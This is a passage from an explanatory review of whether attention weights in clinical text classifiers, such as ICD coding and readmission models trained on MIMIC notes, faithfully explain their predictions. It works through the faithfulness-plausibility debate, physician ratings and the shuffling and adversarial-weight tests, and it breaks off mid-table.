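# Attention weights as explanations of transformer classifications of medical text

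## How attention weights are read from a medical text classifier

A clinical text classifier assigns one or more labels, such as a diagnosis, a billing code or a risk class, to a document from a patient's record, such as a discharge summary, a referral letter or a radiology report. Many of these classifiers are now transformers, neural networks that represent each word in a text using information from the words around it. An attention weight is a number the network computes for how much one word draws on another. Medical papers often highlight the heavily weighted words in a note and present them as the reason for the prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions in this way.

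### What goes in and what comes out

*Clinical Insights* (2024), a review of language models in medicine, describes text classification as a function that maps a document to a label from a fixed set. The document is a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, each a word or a piece of a word. The set of labels can be small. For example, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, trained a model to output a single number, the probability that a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

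A medical text classifier may have to choose from thousands of labels. Hospitals summarise each stay in codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for billing and statistics. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, worked with 8,921 codes, 6,918 of them for diagnoses and the rest for procedures. Their training documents averaged 1,485 tokens and about 16 codes each. Such records don't mark which sentence led the human coder to which code. A tool that could point to the sentence would save a lot of rereading, which partly explains why attention became popular in this field.

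Both groups took their notes from MIMIC-III, the usual public source. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, released the records of patients admitted to critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The database covers 38,597 adults and 49,785 adult admissions, plus several thousand newborns, and includes about two million notes and the ICD-9 codes for each stay. The team removed names and shifted every date into the 22nd century. To get access, researchers must pass a course on protecting human research participants and sign a data use agreement. MIMIC-IV, a successor from the same hospital, is much larger. *M3*, a paper on querying hospital records in plain language, gives its size as about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospitalisations.

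Much of what is known about attention on clinical notes comes from very sick patients in one American city. Huang and colleagues advised hospitals to retrain their model on local notes, since notes differ between institutions and wards. Among the exceptions is *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* (Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model built using 8.8 million notes from a surgical department in Tromsø. The model assigns codes for digestive diseases to Norwegian discharge summaries.

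### Queries, keys and values

The form of attention in all current language models goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. At every stage the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. It multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and gets three new ones. The query is the vector with which a token scores the other tokens. The key is the vector against which the others score it. The value is the information the token passes on when another token attends to it. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

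Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dot products tend to grow with d, the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by √d keeps them in a range where the model can still learn. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so that each row becomes a set of positive attention weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors. Each row in the grid of weights belongs to the token that receives information, and each entry in the row belongs to a token that supplies it.

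A transformer does this many times. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and its own grid of weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another matrix, adds the result to the vector the token already had, and sends the sum through a small feed-forward network, whose output goes to the next layer. The encoder that Vaswani and colleagues described had six layers of eight heads. ClinicalBERT has twelve layers of twelve heads, which makes 144 grids, and the larger of the two models by Ngo and colleagues has 384. ClinicalBERT takes in up to 512 tokens at a time, and an input of that length produces nearly 38 million weights, whereas colouring the words of a note requires one number per word.

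### Three places to read the weights

In the simplest design there is only one set of weights to look at. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, first turned a note into a series of state vectors h₁ to h_T, one per token, using among other encoders a recurrent network that runs through the text in both directions. A single attention layer then scored each state, converted the scores into weights α₁ to α_T with a softmax, and pooled the text into one vector:

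h_α = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

probability = σ(θ · h_α)

Here θ is the classifier's vector of learned weights, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score θ · h_α, called the logit, into a probability. The states serve as the value vectors. Jain and colleagues used this design to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 acute conditions from MIMIC-III notes that averaged between 3,600 and 3,900 tokens. Each token received one weight, regardless of the note's length.

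One set of weights doesn't suit a document with 16 codes, because the evidence for heart failure and the evidence for a broken hip are in different sentences. Mullenbach and colleagues therefore used label-wise attention, in which each code has its own learned vector for scoring the text, and so its own softmax, weighted sum and yes-or-no decision. Their model, CAML, is a convolutional network, not a transformer. Each of its states covers ten neighbouring words, so a high weight marks a ten-word snippet. For code 442.84, "aneurysm of other visceral artery", the snippet described the embolization of a pseudoaneurysm on a branch of the hepatic artery, and the physician who rated the snippets found it informative.

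*Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes* (2024) applies label-wise attention at a coarser level, to whole documents in a patient's file. In the first two days of a stay, diagnostic documents such as echocardiography and radiology reports received the highest weights. Once a discharge summary existed, it received most of the weight. This pattern is sensible, but it is an average over all the codes, so it no longer explains the prediction of any one code.

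A transformer has no separate pooling layer, so the reader has to choose which row of attention weights to read. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the whole text. Developers put an artificial classification token, usually written CLS, in front of the note, and the classifier uses only that token's final state. The reader therefore uses the CLS row, which shows how much CLS drew on each word. In *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Patient Diagnosis Prediction Using Electronic Health Records*, Franz, Shrestha and Paudel (2020) widened the last step of ClinicalBERT to output probabilities for 281 categories of diagnosis at once. All 281 probabilities come from the same CLS state, so the CLS row is the same for hypertension as for sepsis, whereas a label-wise layer would give each diagnosis its own weights.

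For decoders such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral-7B, the row to read is the last token's. A decoder token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, because the model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity and the softmax turns them into zeros. A classification token at the front would have no access to the note, so the classifier uses the state of the last token, the only one that can attend to the whole text. Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification*, adapted GPT-2 to radiology reports from MIMIC-IV in this way, leaving more than 94 per cent of its parameters unchanged.

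A decoder can also write the label as text. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to answer a prompt about a surgical patient with one of five anaesthesia risk classes. The relevant row of attention weights is then the one linked to the output token.

### The usual recipe

For large models, most displays follow the same procedure. It averages the final layer's grids over the heads, keeps the row of the CLS token or the last token, merges word pieces back into words, and colours each word by its weight.

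Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) explained the main steps in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*. They used the CLS token's row of attention weights because everything the classifier uses passes through that token. They chose the last layer because deeper layers hold more abstract representations, and they averaged over its heads to give readers a single score per word. Their texts were film reviews, but medical tools work in much the same way. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for physicians who sort research articles by study design. It takes the final layer of a transformer called XLNet, averages over heads, and shows each word's score as background colour, text brightness or a bar underneath. Chen and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3, merged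 the word pieces and ranked phrases by their scores.

Attention weights are attractive partly because the model already computes them when it classifies a text, so they need no extra runs. Ngo and colleagues chose attention over LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that estimate each word's effect on a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the text. They also called attention "a direct window into the model's decision-making process", a claim that other researchers dispute.

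Each step of this procedure involves a choice that can change the resulting explanation. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) counts the ways to combine or select heads and layers and then reduce the resulting matrix to one score per token. For a model with H heads per layer and M layers, there are (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 ways. A model with 12 heads per layer and 12 layers therefore has 784 potentially different explanations for one prediction.

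Averaging can also hide a high weight in a single head. If one head of twelve puts 0.9 of its weight on "sepsis" and the others put none there, the average is 0.075. Some authors print the weights of one head instead. Huang and colleagues showed a head of ClinicalBERT that gave high weight to "chronic" and "acute" whichever token supplied the query, and Franz and colleagues showed one that gave high weight to "failure". It is reasonable to give these words high weight for a sick patient, but each model has 143 other heads, and a reader who sees one map cannot know how typical it is.

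### A four-word example

Take a pneumonia classifier with a single pooling layer, and a note that consists of four tokens: "denies", "fever", "productive", "cough". Up to the sigmoid the classifier is linear, so θ can move inside the sum:

logit = θ · (α₁h₁ + … + α₄h₄) = α₁(θ · h₁) + … + α₄(θ · h₄)

Each θ · h is the amount a token's value vector would add to the logit if that token had all the attention weight. The token's actual contribution is θ · h times its attention weight. Suppose the numbers are as follows and the logit has no constant term.

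| Token | Attention weight | Effect on the logit at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| denies | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| fever | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| productive | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| cough | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.40 |

The logit is 1.40, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.40), or about 0.80. The classifier outputs pneumonia.

An attention display shows only the column of weights. The two darkest words here, "cough" and "productive", are also the two that contribute most. But "fever" gets twice as much colour as "denies", even though their contributions are the same size and cancel out. "Denies" counts against pneumonia, but the display shows it as faint support because an attention weight is never negative. Bhan and colleagues had the same problem when they compared attention with LIME and SHAP, whose scores can be negative.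 They set the negative scores to zero so that they could show all the methods in one shade of blue.

The contributions also belong to positions in the text more than to words. In a recurrent network or a transformer, the state at "fever" already contains some information about the preceding "denies", which may be why the effect of "fever" is only 0.5. The table's simple arithmetic doesn't apply to a large transformer, where the weighted average from the last layer is added to the existing state of the CLS token or the last token, then passes through a feed-forward network before the classifier uses it. Some of the weight also often goes to an attention sink, a token that contributes almost nothing to the average.

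### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties one might want in an explanation, such as a note coloured by attention weight. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, which for a classifier means what the prediction depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

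Suppose most of the pneumonia patients in a hospital's training data went home on the antibiotic azithromycin, and the classifier has come to rely on that word in the medication list. A new discharge summary mentions azithromycin and a productive cough. The classifier predicts pneumonia, and the display colours "productive cough". Any physician would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful because the prediction depended on the drug. This becomes harmful when a later patient has chronic lung disease, coughs every morning and takes azithromycin long-term to prevent flare-ups. The classifier again predicts pneumonia and the display again colours the cough, so the physician gets no hint of the mistake. Colouring "azithromycin" would have looked odd but been far more useful to the physician.

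Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also warn against judging faithfulness by asking the people who read the explanations. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so a physician's approval shows only that the explanation is plausible.

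Highlighted words can help readers make better decisions without explaining the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that researchers should not expect perfect faithfulness, and should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

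When a classifier labels a note "pneumonia" and the display colours "productive cough", can the clinician conclude that the prediction depended on those words? In the dispute over attention in medicine, some hold that the weights explain predictions, others that they do not, and others that they can under conditions someone has to check.

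## The case for attention as an explanation of clinical predictions

Researchers who present attention weights as explanations usually start by noting that the weights come from the classifier itself. LIME and SHAP estimate a word's effect from outside the classifier, and LIME does so with a second, simpler model that may approximate it poorly. An attention weight involves no such estimate, because it is the exact number by which the classifier multiplied a value vector when computing its prediction. If the weight is zero, the value vector adds nothing at that step, however important the word looks to a physician. Ngo and colleagues preferred attention for their Norwegian coding model largely for this reason.

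Attention also saves computing time, because it needs no extra runs of the model. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 takes an average of 2.25 seconds to classify a surgical patient. At that speed, a method that had to run the model on a thousand altered copies of each record, one after another, would take more than 37 minutes per patient.

The idea is persuasive, though, because the highest weights tend to fall on text relevant to the predicted code. Most of a discharge summary has nothing to do with any given code, and the training data don't mark the sentences that support it. If the highest weight for an aneurysm code still falls on the description of an aneurysm, that is unlikely to be luck. The classifier must have learned something about which text goes with which code.

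Doctors also have to act on the output. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) argue in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* that a prediction can support a decision only if it comes with a justification that lets the clinician follow it up or discard it. Highlighted words look like an easy way to provide one.

### Separate weights for every diagnosis

Attention is easiest to defend as an explanation in models with label-wise attention, since each diagnosis then has its own weights. Mullenbach and colleagues designed CAML around the conjecture that the evidence for a code is in a short stretch of text, which can be anywhere in the discharge summary and differs from code to code.

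CAML represents each word by a vector of 100 numbers. A convolutional filter slides along the document and turns every run of ten neighbouring words into a state of 50 numbers, which gives the states h₁ to h_N. For each code the model then computes

α = softmax(Hᵀu)

v = α₁h₁ + … + α_N h_N

probability = σ(β · v + b)

H holds all the states side by side, u scores each position for this code, and v is the pooled document. The vector β determines which features of v count for or against the code, and b is a constant. Each code has its own u, β and b, but all codes share the same states.

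Attention seems to have made CAML more accurate. Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 discharge summaries and measured it by micro-F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed codes and wrongly assigned ones. CAML scored 0.539. A convolutional network without attention, which kept only the highest value of each feature across the document, scored 0.419 despite having more parameters. The team credited attention with the improvement. A defender can therefore fairly say that the weights contribute to CAML's predictions.

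But u and β are different vectors, and nothing in the training forces them to match. A position can get a high weight from u even when the product of β and its state lowers the code's logit, as happened with "denies" in the four-word example. Multiplying each weight by β · h would have given the position's actual contribution to the logit with almost no extra computation. CAML's explanations use only the weights and show the text around the highest one.

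In ProtoPatient, van Aken and colleagues used label-wise attention to imitate a doctor who compares a new patient with earlier ones. The model predicts diagnoses from what is known at admission. Its data are 48,745 admission notes, which the team assembled from the relevant sections of MIMIC-III discharge summaries, with 1,266 groups of ICD-9 diagnoses as labels. An encoder called PubMedBERT, whose developers trained it on biomedical articles, turns the note into one state per token. As in CAML, a learned attention vector for each diagnosis pools the states into one vector v. The model then measures how far v lies from the diagnosis's prototype p, a learned vector that stands for a typical patient:

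score = σ(−‖v − p‖)

A shorter distance gives a higher score. As a justification, the doctor sees the highlighted parts of the new note beside those of a prototypical patient, the training patient whose pooled vector is closest to the prototype. In one example, a bicycle had struck a pedestrian, who was unconscious for six minutes and had a coma score of 9. The display put these details next to an earlier patient's loss of consciousness and coma score of 10. This is easy for a doctor to follow, but the model compares the new note's pooled vector with the prototype and never matches phrases between the two notes.

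Here too, the model with attention made better predictions. Van Aken and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient with a diagnosis scores higher than one without it. Averaged over diagnoses, ProtoPatient's AUC was 86.9 per cent, compared with 81.9 for a prototype network without label-wise attention. Some of the gain came from shorter vectors, since ProtoPatient reached only 83.6 with full-length ones.

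The argument from sensible words is weaker for one variant. To help with rare diagnoses, the team set each attention vector before training to the average of five to ten words typical of the diagnosis. This raised the AUC to 87.9 per cent, but it also meant that attention pointed at disease-related words from the start, so finding such words highlighted afterwards is less surprising.

### What doctors thought of the highlighted words

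Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random from their test set and used four methods to pick a snippet for each. Each snippet was four words plus five words of context on either side. One physician saw each code, its description and the snippets, but not the names of the methods. He marked every snippet he thought adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

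| Method | How it picks the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Highest attention weight for the code | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | Closest word match with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Highest total of the words' coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | Features that counted most after pooling | 36 | 13 |

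CAML did no better than word matching, which involves no classifier. Word matching compares the note with the official description of the code, so it would return the same snippet whatever CAML's prediction depended on. If the physician approved of both methods' snippets about equally often, his approval doesn't show whether a snippet explains the model's prediction or only resembles the code's description. Word matching did have an advantage, because the team left out the cases where it found no overlap between note and description, about 12 per cent of the pairs of notes and codes in the test set.

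It is also unclear whether the 22 highly informative snippets are among the 46. If they are, more than half of CAML's snippets did not satisfy the physician, compared with about a third if they aren't.

Results varied by case. For systolic heart failure, CAML picked a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not mark as informative, while logistic regression picked a mention of systolic dysfunction, which he rated highly informative. For the aneurysm code, both methods picked the same passage. Logistic regression has no attention and ignores word order, so models that work quite differently can highlight the same text. Mullenbach and colleagues describe CAML's snippets as the most influential in the prediction, but they did not test influence and measured only how plausible one physician found the snippets.

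Van Aken and colleagues asked two doctors, a specialist and a resident, to review 20 patient letters with 203 diagnoses. The doctors first looked at the earlier patients chosen as prototypes for 23 principal diagnoses. In 21 cases the prototype showed typical signs of the disease, and in 17 the doctors found the comparison helpful. They then rated the highlighted words for all 203 diagnoses, including those the model had missed.

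| ProtoPatient's output | Mostly relevant | Partly relevant | Hardly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 78 | 3 | 7 |
| False alarm | 50 | 12 | 9 |
| Missed diagnosis | 22 | 10 | 12 |

The highlights were mostly relevant in 150 of the 203 cases, which is a good result for plausibility. But 50 of the 71 false alarms also had mostly relevant highlights. Of the diagnoses the model predicted, 55 per cent were correct, and this rose only to 61 per cent among those with mostly relevant highlights. Poor highlights were more informative, since only 10 of the 31 predicted diagnoses without mostly relevant highlights were correct.

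Attention can reasonably highlight medically relevant words even when the prediction is a false positive. Untreated hypertension, for example, is a real risk factor for heart failure, including in patients who turn out not to have heart failure. But a doctor who trusts a prediction because the highlighted words make sense will often be wrong.

The words with the highest attention weights for pneumonia were "pneumonia", "cough" and "PNA", an abbreviation for pneumonia. For sepsis, the top fifteen included "sepsis" and the antibiotic vancomycin. These words fit the diagnoses, but they often point to something the doctor who wrote the note already suspected or had begun to treat.

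### A test by masking

Van Aken and colleagues also tested faithfulness, which none of the other teams in this section did for their attention weights. They masked the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest weights, then 20 per cent, and so on until the whole note was masked, and measured the model's performance at each step. If the high-weight tokens matter to the prediction, performance should drop early. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score means a more faithful explanation.

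The procedure takes a lot of computing, so van Aken and colleagues limited it to sepsis, intracerebral haemorrhage and pneumonia. They compared ProtoPatient's attention with LIME, with a method that blanks out parts of the input, and with two methods that use the network's gradients. Attention had the lowest score for all three diagnoses, and they took this as proof that it was the most faithful.

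The comparison doesn't prove that attention is a better guide than LIME, because LIME and the other rival methods were run on a different model, an ordinary PubMedBERT classifier. How fast performance collapses depends on the classifier as well as on the ranking of the words. A model that relies on a handful of words will fail quickly under any reasonable ranking, while one that draws on evidence from the whole note will hold up longer, even if the explanation ranks its words perfectly. A fair comparison would have run LIME on ProtoPatient itself. The result is still some evidence that ProtoPatient depends on the words it highlights.

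### Weights from inside a language model

ClinicalBERT has no label-wise layer, so Huang and colleagues examined the attention heads inside the transformer. In a paper first posted in 2019, they gave the model one sentence about a man with heart failure, fluid overload and sepsis, and plotted the weights of the head that gives more weight to "chronic" and "acute". They concluded that a high weight between two tokens means their interaction "is predictive of readmission", and noted that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor.

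Huang and colleagues gave no evidence for this beyond the figure. ClinicalBERT had learned to fill in masked words in clinical notes before the team trained it to predict readmission, and this head's preference might be left over from that earlier training. Comparing the head before and after the readmission training would have helped settle this, as would deleting "chronic" to see whether the predicted risk changed. They tested neither faithfulness nor plausibility, unless their own remark about "chronic" counts as a plausibility judgement.

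There is a further gap between the figure and a patient's risk score. A patient's notes are usually too long for ClinicalBERT to take in at once, so it splits them into n pieces, computes a probability for each, and combines them:

risk = (P_max + P_mean × n/2) / (1 + n/2)

With four pieces, the highest probability of any piece (P_max) makes up a third of the score and the average (P_mean) two thirds. Attention weights exist only within a piece, so they cannot show which piece raised the patient's risk score, and that may be the first thing a doctor wants to know.

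Researchers have also applied the practice to much larger models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to assign anaesthesia risk classes, which run from I for a healthy patient to V for one close to death. They used the records of 24,491 surgical patients at a hospital in New Taipei, keeping 4,899 for testing. The model classified 78.0 per cent of the test patients correctly, but it misclassified every patient in class I. XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, reached 81.5 per cent, and assigning every patient to class II would have been right about 62 per cent of the time.

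To explain the predictions, the team used the usual method of ranking phrases by their share of the output token's attention. For one class III patient, the top 30 included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". For patients in classes II and IV, terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and "hypokalemia" (low potassium) received high weights. An anaesthetist would probably consider all of these terms relevant.

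However, the input made this outcome more likely. Before training, the team had converted laboratory values into diagnostic terms such as "anemia" and "renal impairment" and removed common function words from the earlier discharge notes. In text so dense with medical terms, even randomly chosen phrases would often look clinical.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing what the model depended on. When they left the anaesthesia plan out of the input, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 73.4 per cent. The plan evidently carried information that the model used, perhaps because anaesthetists choose it partly with the risk class in mind. The paper names only a few of the 30 high-attention phrases. These are illnesses, test findings and the patient's age, but the plan may have been among the rest, and nobody compared the attention results with the effect of removing the plan.

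Chen and colleagues write that their attention display confirms the model's focus on terms that mirror clinical reasoning. But they also report high weights on administrative words, cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace that disputes attention as explanation, and advise readers to treat the analysis as exploratory. They did not test whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its classifications. Two anaesthetists reviewed 40 cases, but they rated the model's written explanations, not the attention weights.

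Wei, Shao and colleagues had a similar mismatch in *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement* (2026). They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on records from Tanzania's national HIV programme to predict, among other things, which patients would miss an appointment by 28 days or more. The full data covered 261,192 people in two regions. The model's AUC was 0.77 on held-out records from the region it was trained on and 0.71 in the other region, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 for a conventional method.

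The keywords with the highest attention scores were "sex", "age", "gaps in follow-up care", "delayed appointments", "missed appointments" and "ART adherence" (ART is antiretroviral therapy). Wei and colleagues took these to be the most critical factors for the prediction. They are reasonable factors, but the last four come almost word for word from the team's own prompt, which asked Llama to summarize each patient's history and suggested covering these four topics. The summaries were part of the model's input, so the phrases were bound to be common in it.

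A second version of the model received both the summary and the detailed record, and it gave the most attention to the summary. The performance figures lend some support to this weighting. The version with summaries alone had an AUC of 0.76 in the first region, only 0.01 lower than the version with both, so most of the useful information was in the summary. But the team did not train a version on the detailed records alone, which would have shown whether the model needed the summary at all.

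Two HIV physicians in Tanzania read the summaries of 20 patients, made their own predictions and then judged the model's written reasons. They agreed with the model on 13 patients and found its reasons sensible for 12 of them. They judged the reasons unhelpful for the other seven, although the model was right about four of those patients. The physicians approved of the reasons only when they agreed with the prediction, as one would expect if they were rating plausibility. Their judgments have no bearing on the attention scores, which they did not rate. Wei and colleagues did not test whether those scores were faithful.

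### Which pattern would have counted against the model

If attention is evidence about how a model works, some patterns of attention should count against the model. Ngo and colleagues make it hard to say which, because they interpreted two different patterns favorably. They ran both sizes of their coding model on one Norwegian clinical text that they had ChatGPT write, and pooled the weights over all layers and heads. In the smaller model, attention was spread fairly evenly over the text, with higher weights on terms such as "blødning" (bleeding) and "Crohns sykdom" (Crohn's disease). They interpreted the even spread as a sign of comprehensive understanding. In the larger model, the weights were more concentrated on diagnostic phrases, which they interpreted as a sign of focus and confidence.

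Attention was read as a good sign both when it was spread evenly and when it was concentrated. Each reading is possible on its own, but together they leave few attention patterns that would have counted as a bad result.

An attention map can be even because the model has understood the text broadly, because it has learned nothing, or because the map averages many heads that each pick out a single word. A layer that has learned nothing tends to give every token a similar score, and the softmax turns similar scores into similar weights. Averaging twelve heads that each put all their weight on a different one of twelve words also gives a perfectly even map, and the smaller model has 144 heads to average over.

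Researchers have also disagreed about whether high weights on irrelevant words are a bad sign. Chen and colleagues found some and attributed them to the probabilistic nature of attention. In van Aken and colleagues' study, doctors found stop words and punctuation highlighted for common conditions such as hypertension and anaemia, and the team concluded that the attention vectors had failed to learn the relevant tokens. They also noted that the model predicted these conditions less well, which gives their conclusion some independent support.

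A high weight on a comma may mean that the display misrepresents the model, or that the model really depends on the comma, in which case the display is faithful and the model is bad. The weights alone can't show which is true, and the same problem applies to high weights on sensible words. Researchers now also read weights by eye outside clinical notes. For example, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, inferred from the share of attention on the date that their forecasting model relied on temporal context.

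Ngo and colleagues could have tested their interpretation with a few more runs. If the model assigns the code for Crohn's disease to the synthetic text, deleting the highly weighted terms "Crohns sykdom" and "inflammatorisk tarmsykdom" (inflammatory bowel disease) should lower the code's probability much more than deleting the same number of words with low weights. If deleting them made no difference, the highlighted words would not be the reason for the prediction, however well they suit the diagnosis. Researchers have since run similar tests on other medical coding models.

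## The case against attention as an explanation

If a classifier predicted pneumonia because it attended to "productive cough", then attention to quite different words should have produced a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested claims of this kind on ten text datasets. They listed Mullenbach and colleagues' work on CAML among the papers that claim attention makes models interpretable, and admitted that one of the two researchers had made a similar claim himself.

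"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights should meet two conditions if they faithfully explain a prediction. Words with high weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and a different set of weights should change the prediction. If a different set gives the same prediction, it explains that prediction just as well as the original set.

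The texts included film reviews, tweets, news and two sets of discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one set, the model predicted whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a single attention layer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained a projection model, which transforms each word on its own, so a word's state contains no information about its neighbours.

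### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient is the rate at which the output ŷ changes when the input x_t for the word at position t changes slightly:

g_t = |∂ŷ / ∂x_t|

They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted:

Δŷ_t = TVD(ŷ without word t, ŷ)

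Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities of "yes".

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

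For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, on posts about baseball and hockey, to 0.47. The two medical tasks were near the top of this range, at 0.38 to 0.47. The projection model's averages on the same summaries were much higher, at 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's averages were lower because its states can mix in information from anywhere in the note.

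One objection is that τ counts every pair equally. A summary of 2,000 tokens has about two million pairs, and most of them compare words that hardly matter. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, considered τ misleading for this reason and used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values. They found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.63 for anaemia and 0.65 for diabetes. They also trained a second network to pick out a small part of each text from which the LSTM could still predict accurately. For anaemia, this part made up 19 per cent of the text and received 61 per cent of the attention. The weights therefore carry information about which words matter, although a reader can't tell which of the highlighted words account for the other 39 per cent.

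Jain and Wallace conceded that unimportant words might add noise to the correlations they measured. But that noise should also have weakened the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was typically more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention.

That reply works for the LSTM but not for a transformer. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with LIME, two versions of SHAP and two gradient-based methods. The other methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another on an LSTM, but 0.11 on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Attention's average τ with them was 0.18 on the LSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On the transformer, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed among themselves, so a low correlation there is not evidence against attention in particular.

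Neely and colleagues recommended replacing agreement tests with diagnostic tests of explanation quality. A year later, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they recommended having people check whether explanations match human intuition, which would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace's other tests changed only the attention weights. In the simpler one, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the model's output. For example, the model gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on "waste". Shuffling changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which a few words had most of the weight and shuffling made little difference.

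They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights α while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For a single new set α′, the problem is:

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α′), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.01 for classification, so a probability of 0.80 could move only to 0.79 or 0.81. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are:

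JSD(α′, α) = ½ Σ α′ ln(α′/m) + ½ Σ α ln(α/m), where m = (α′ + α)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output nearly unchanged, and they often found sets whose divergence from the original was close to this maximum. For the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible for the output.

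Diabetes was an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace thought a few words in these summaries were near-certain signs of diabetes. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, later found a stronger version of the same effect. Any change they made to the weights reduced the F1 score to zero, which means the model no longer identified any diabetic patient correctly.

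The results for anaemia suggest that the weights matter more in medical text than the title *Attention is not Explanation* implies. Shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score for anaemia from 92.4 to 70.0 per cent, but lowered it by only 5 points on sentences from film reviews and 4 on news.

### Why different weights can give the same prediction

The earlier pneumonia example shows how this happens. Each token adds to the logit its attention weight times the effect it would have at full weight. The table gives the original weights and two alternatives.

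| Token | Effect at full weight | Original weights | "Cough" at zero | Most different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| denies | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| fever | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| productive | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| cough | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
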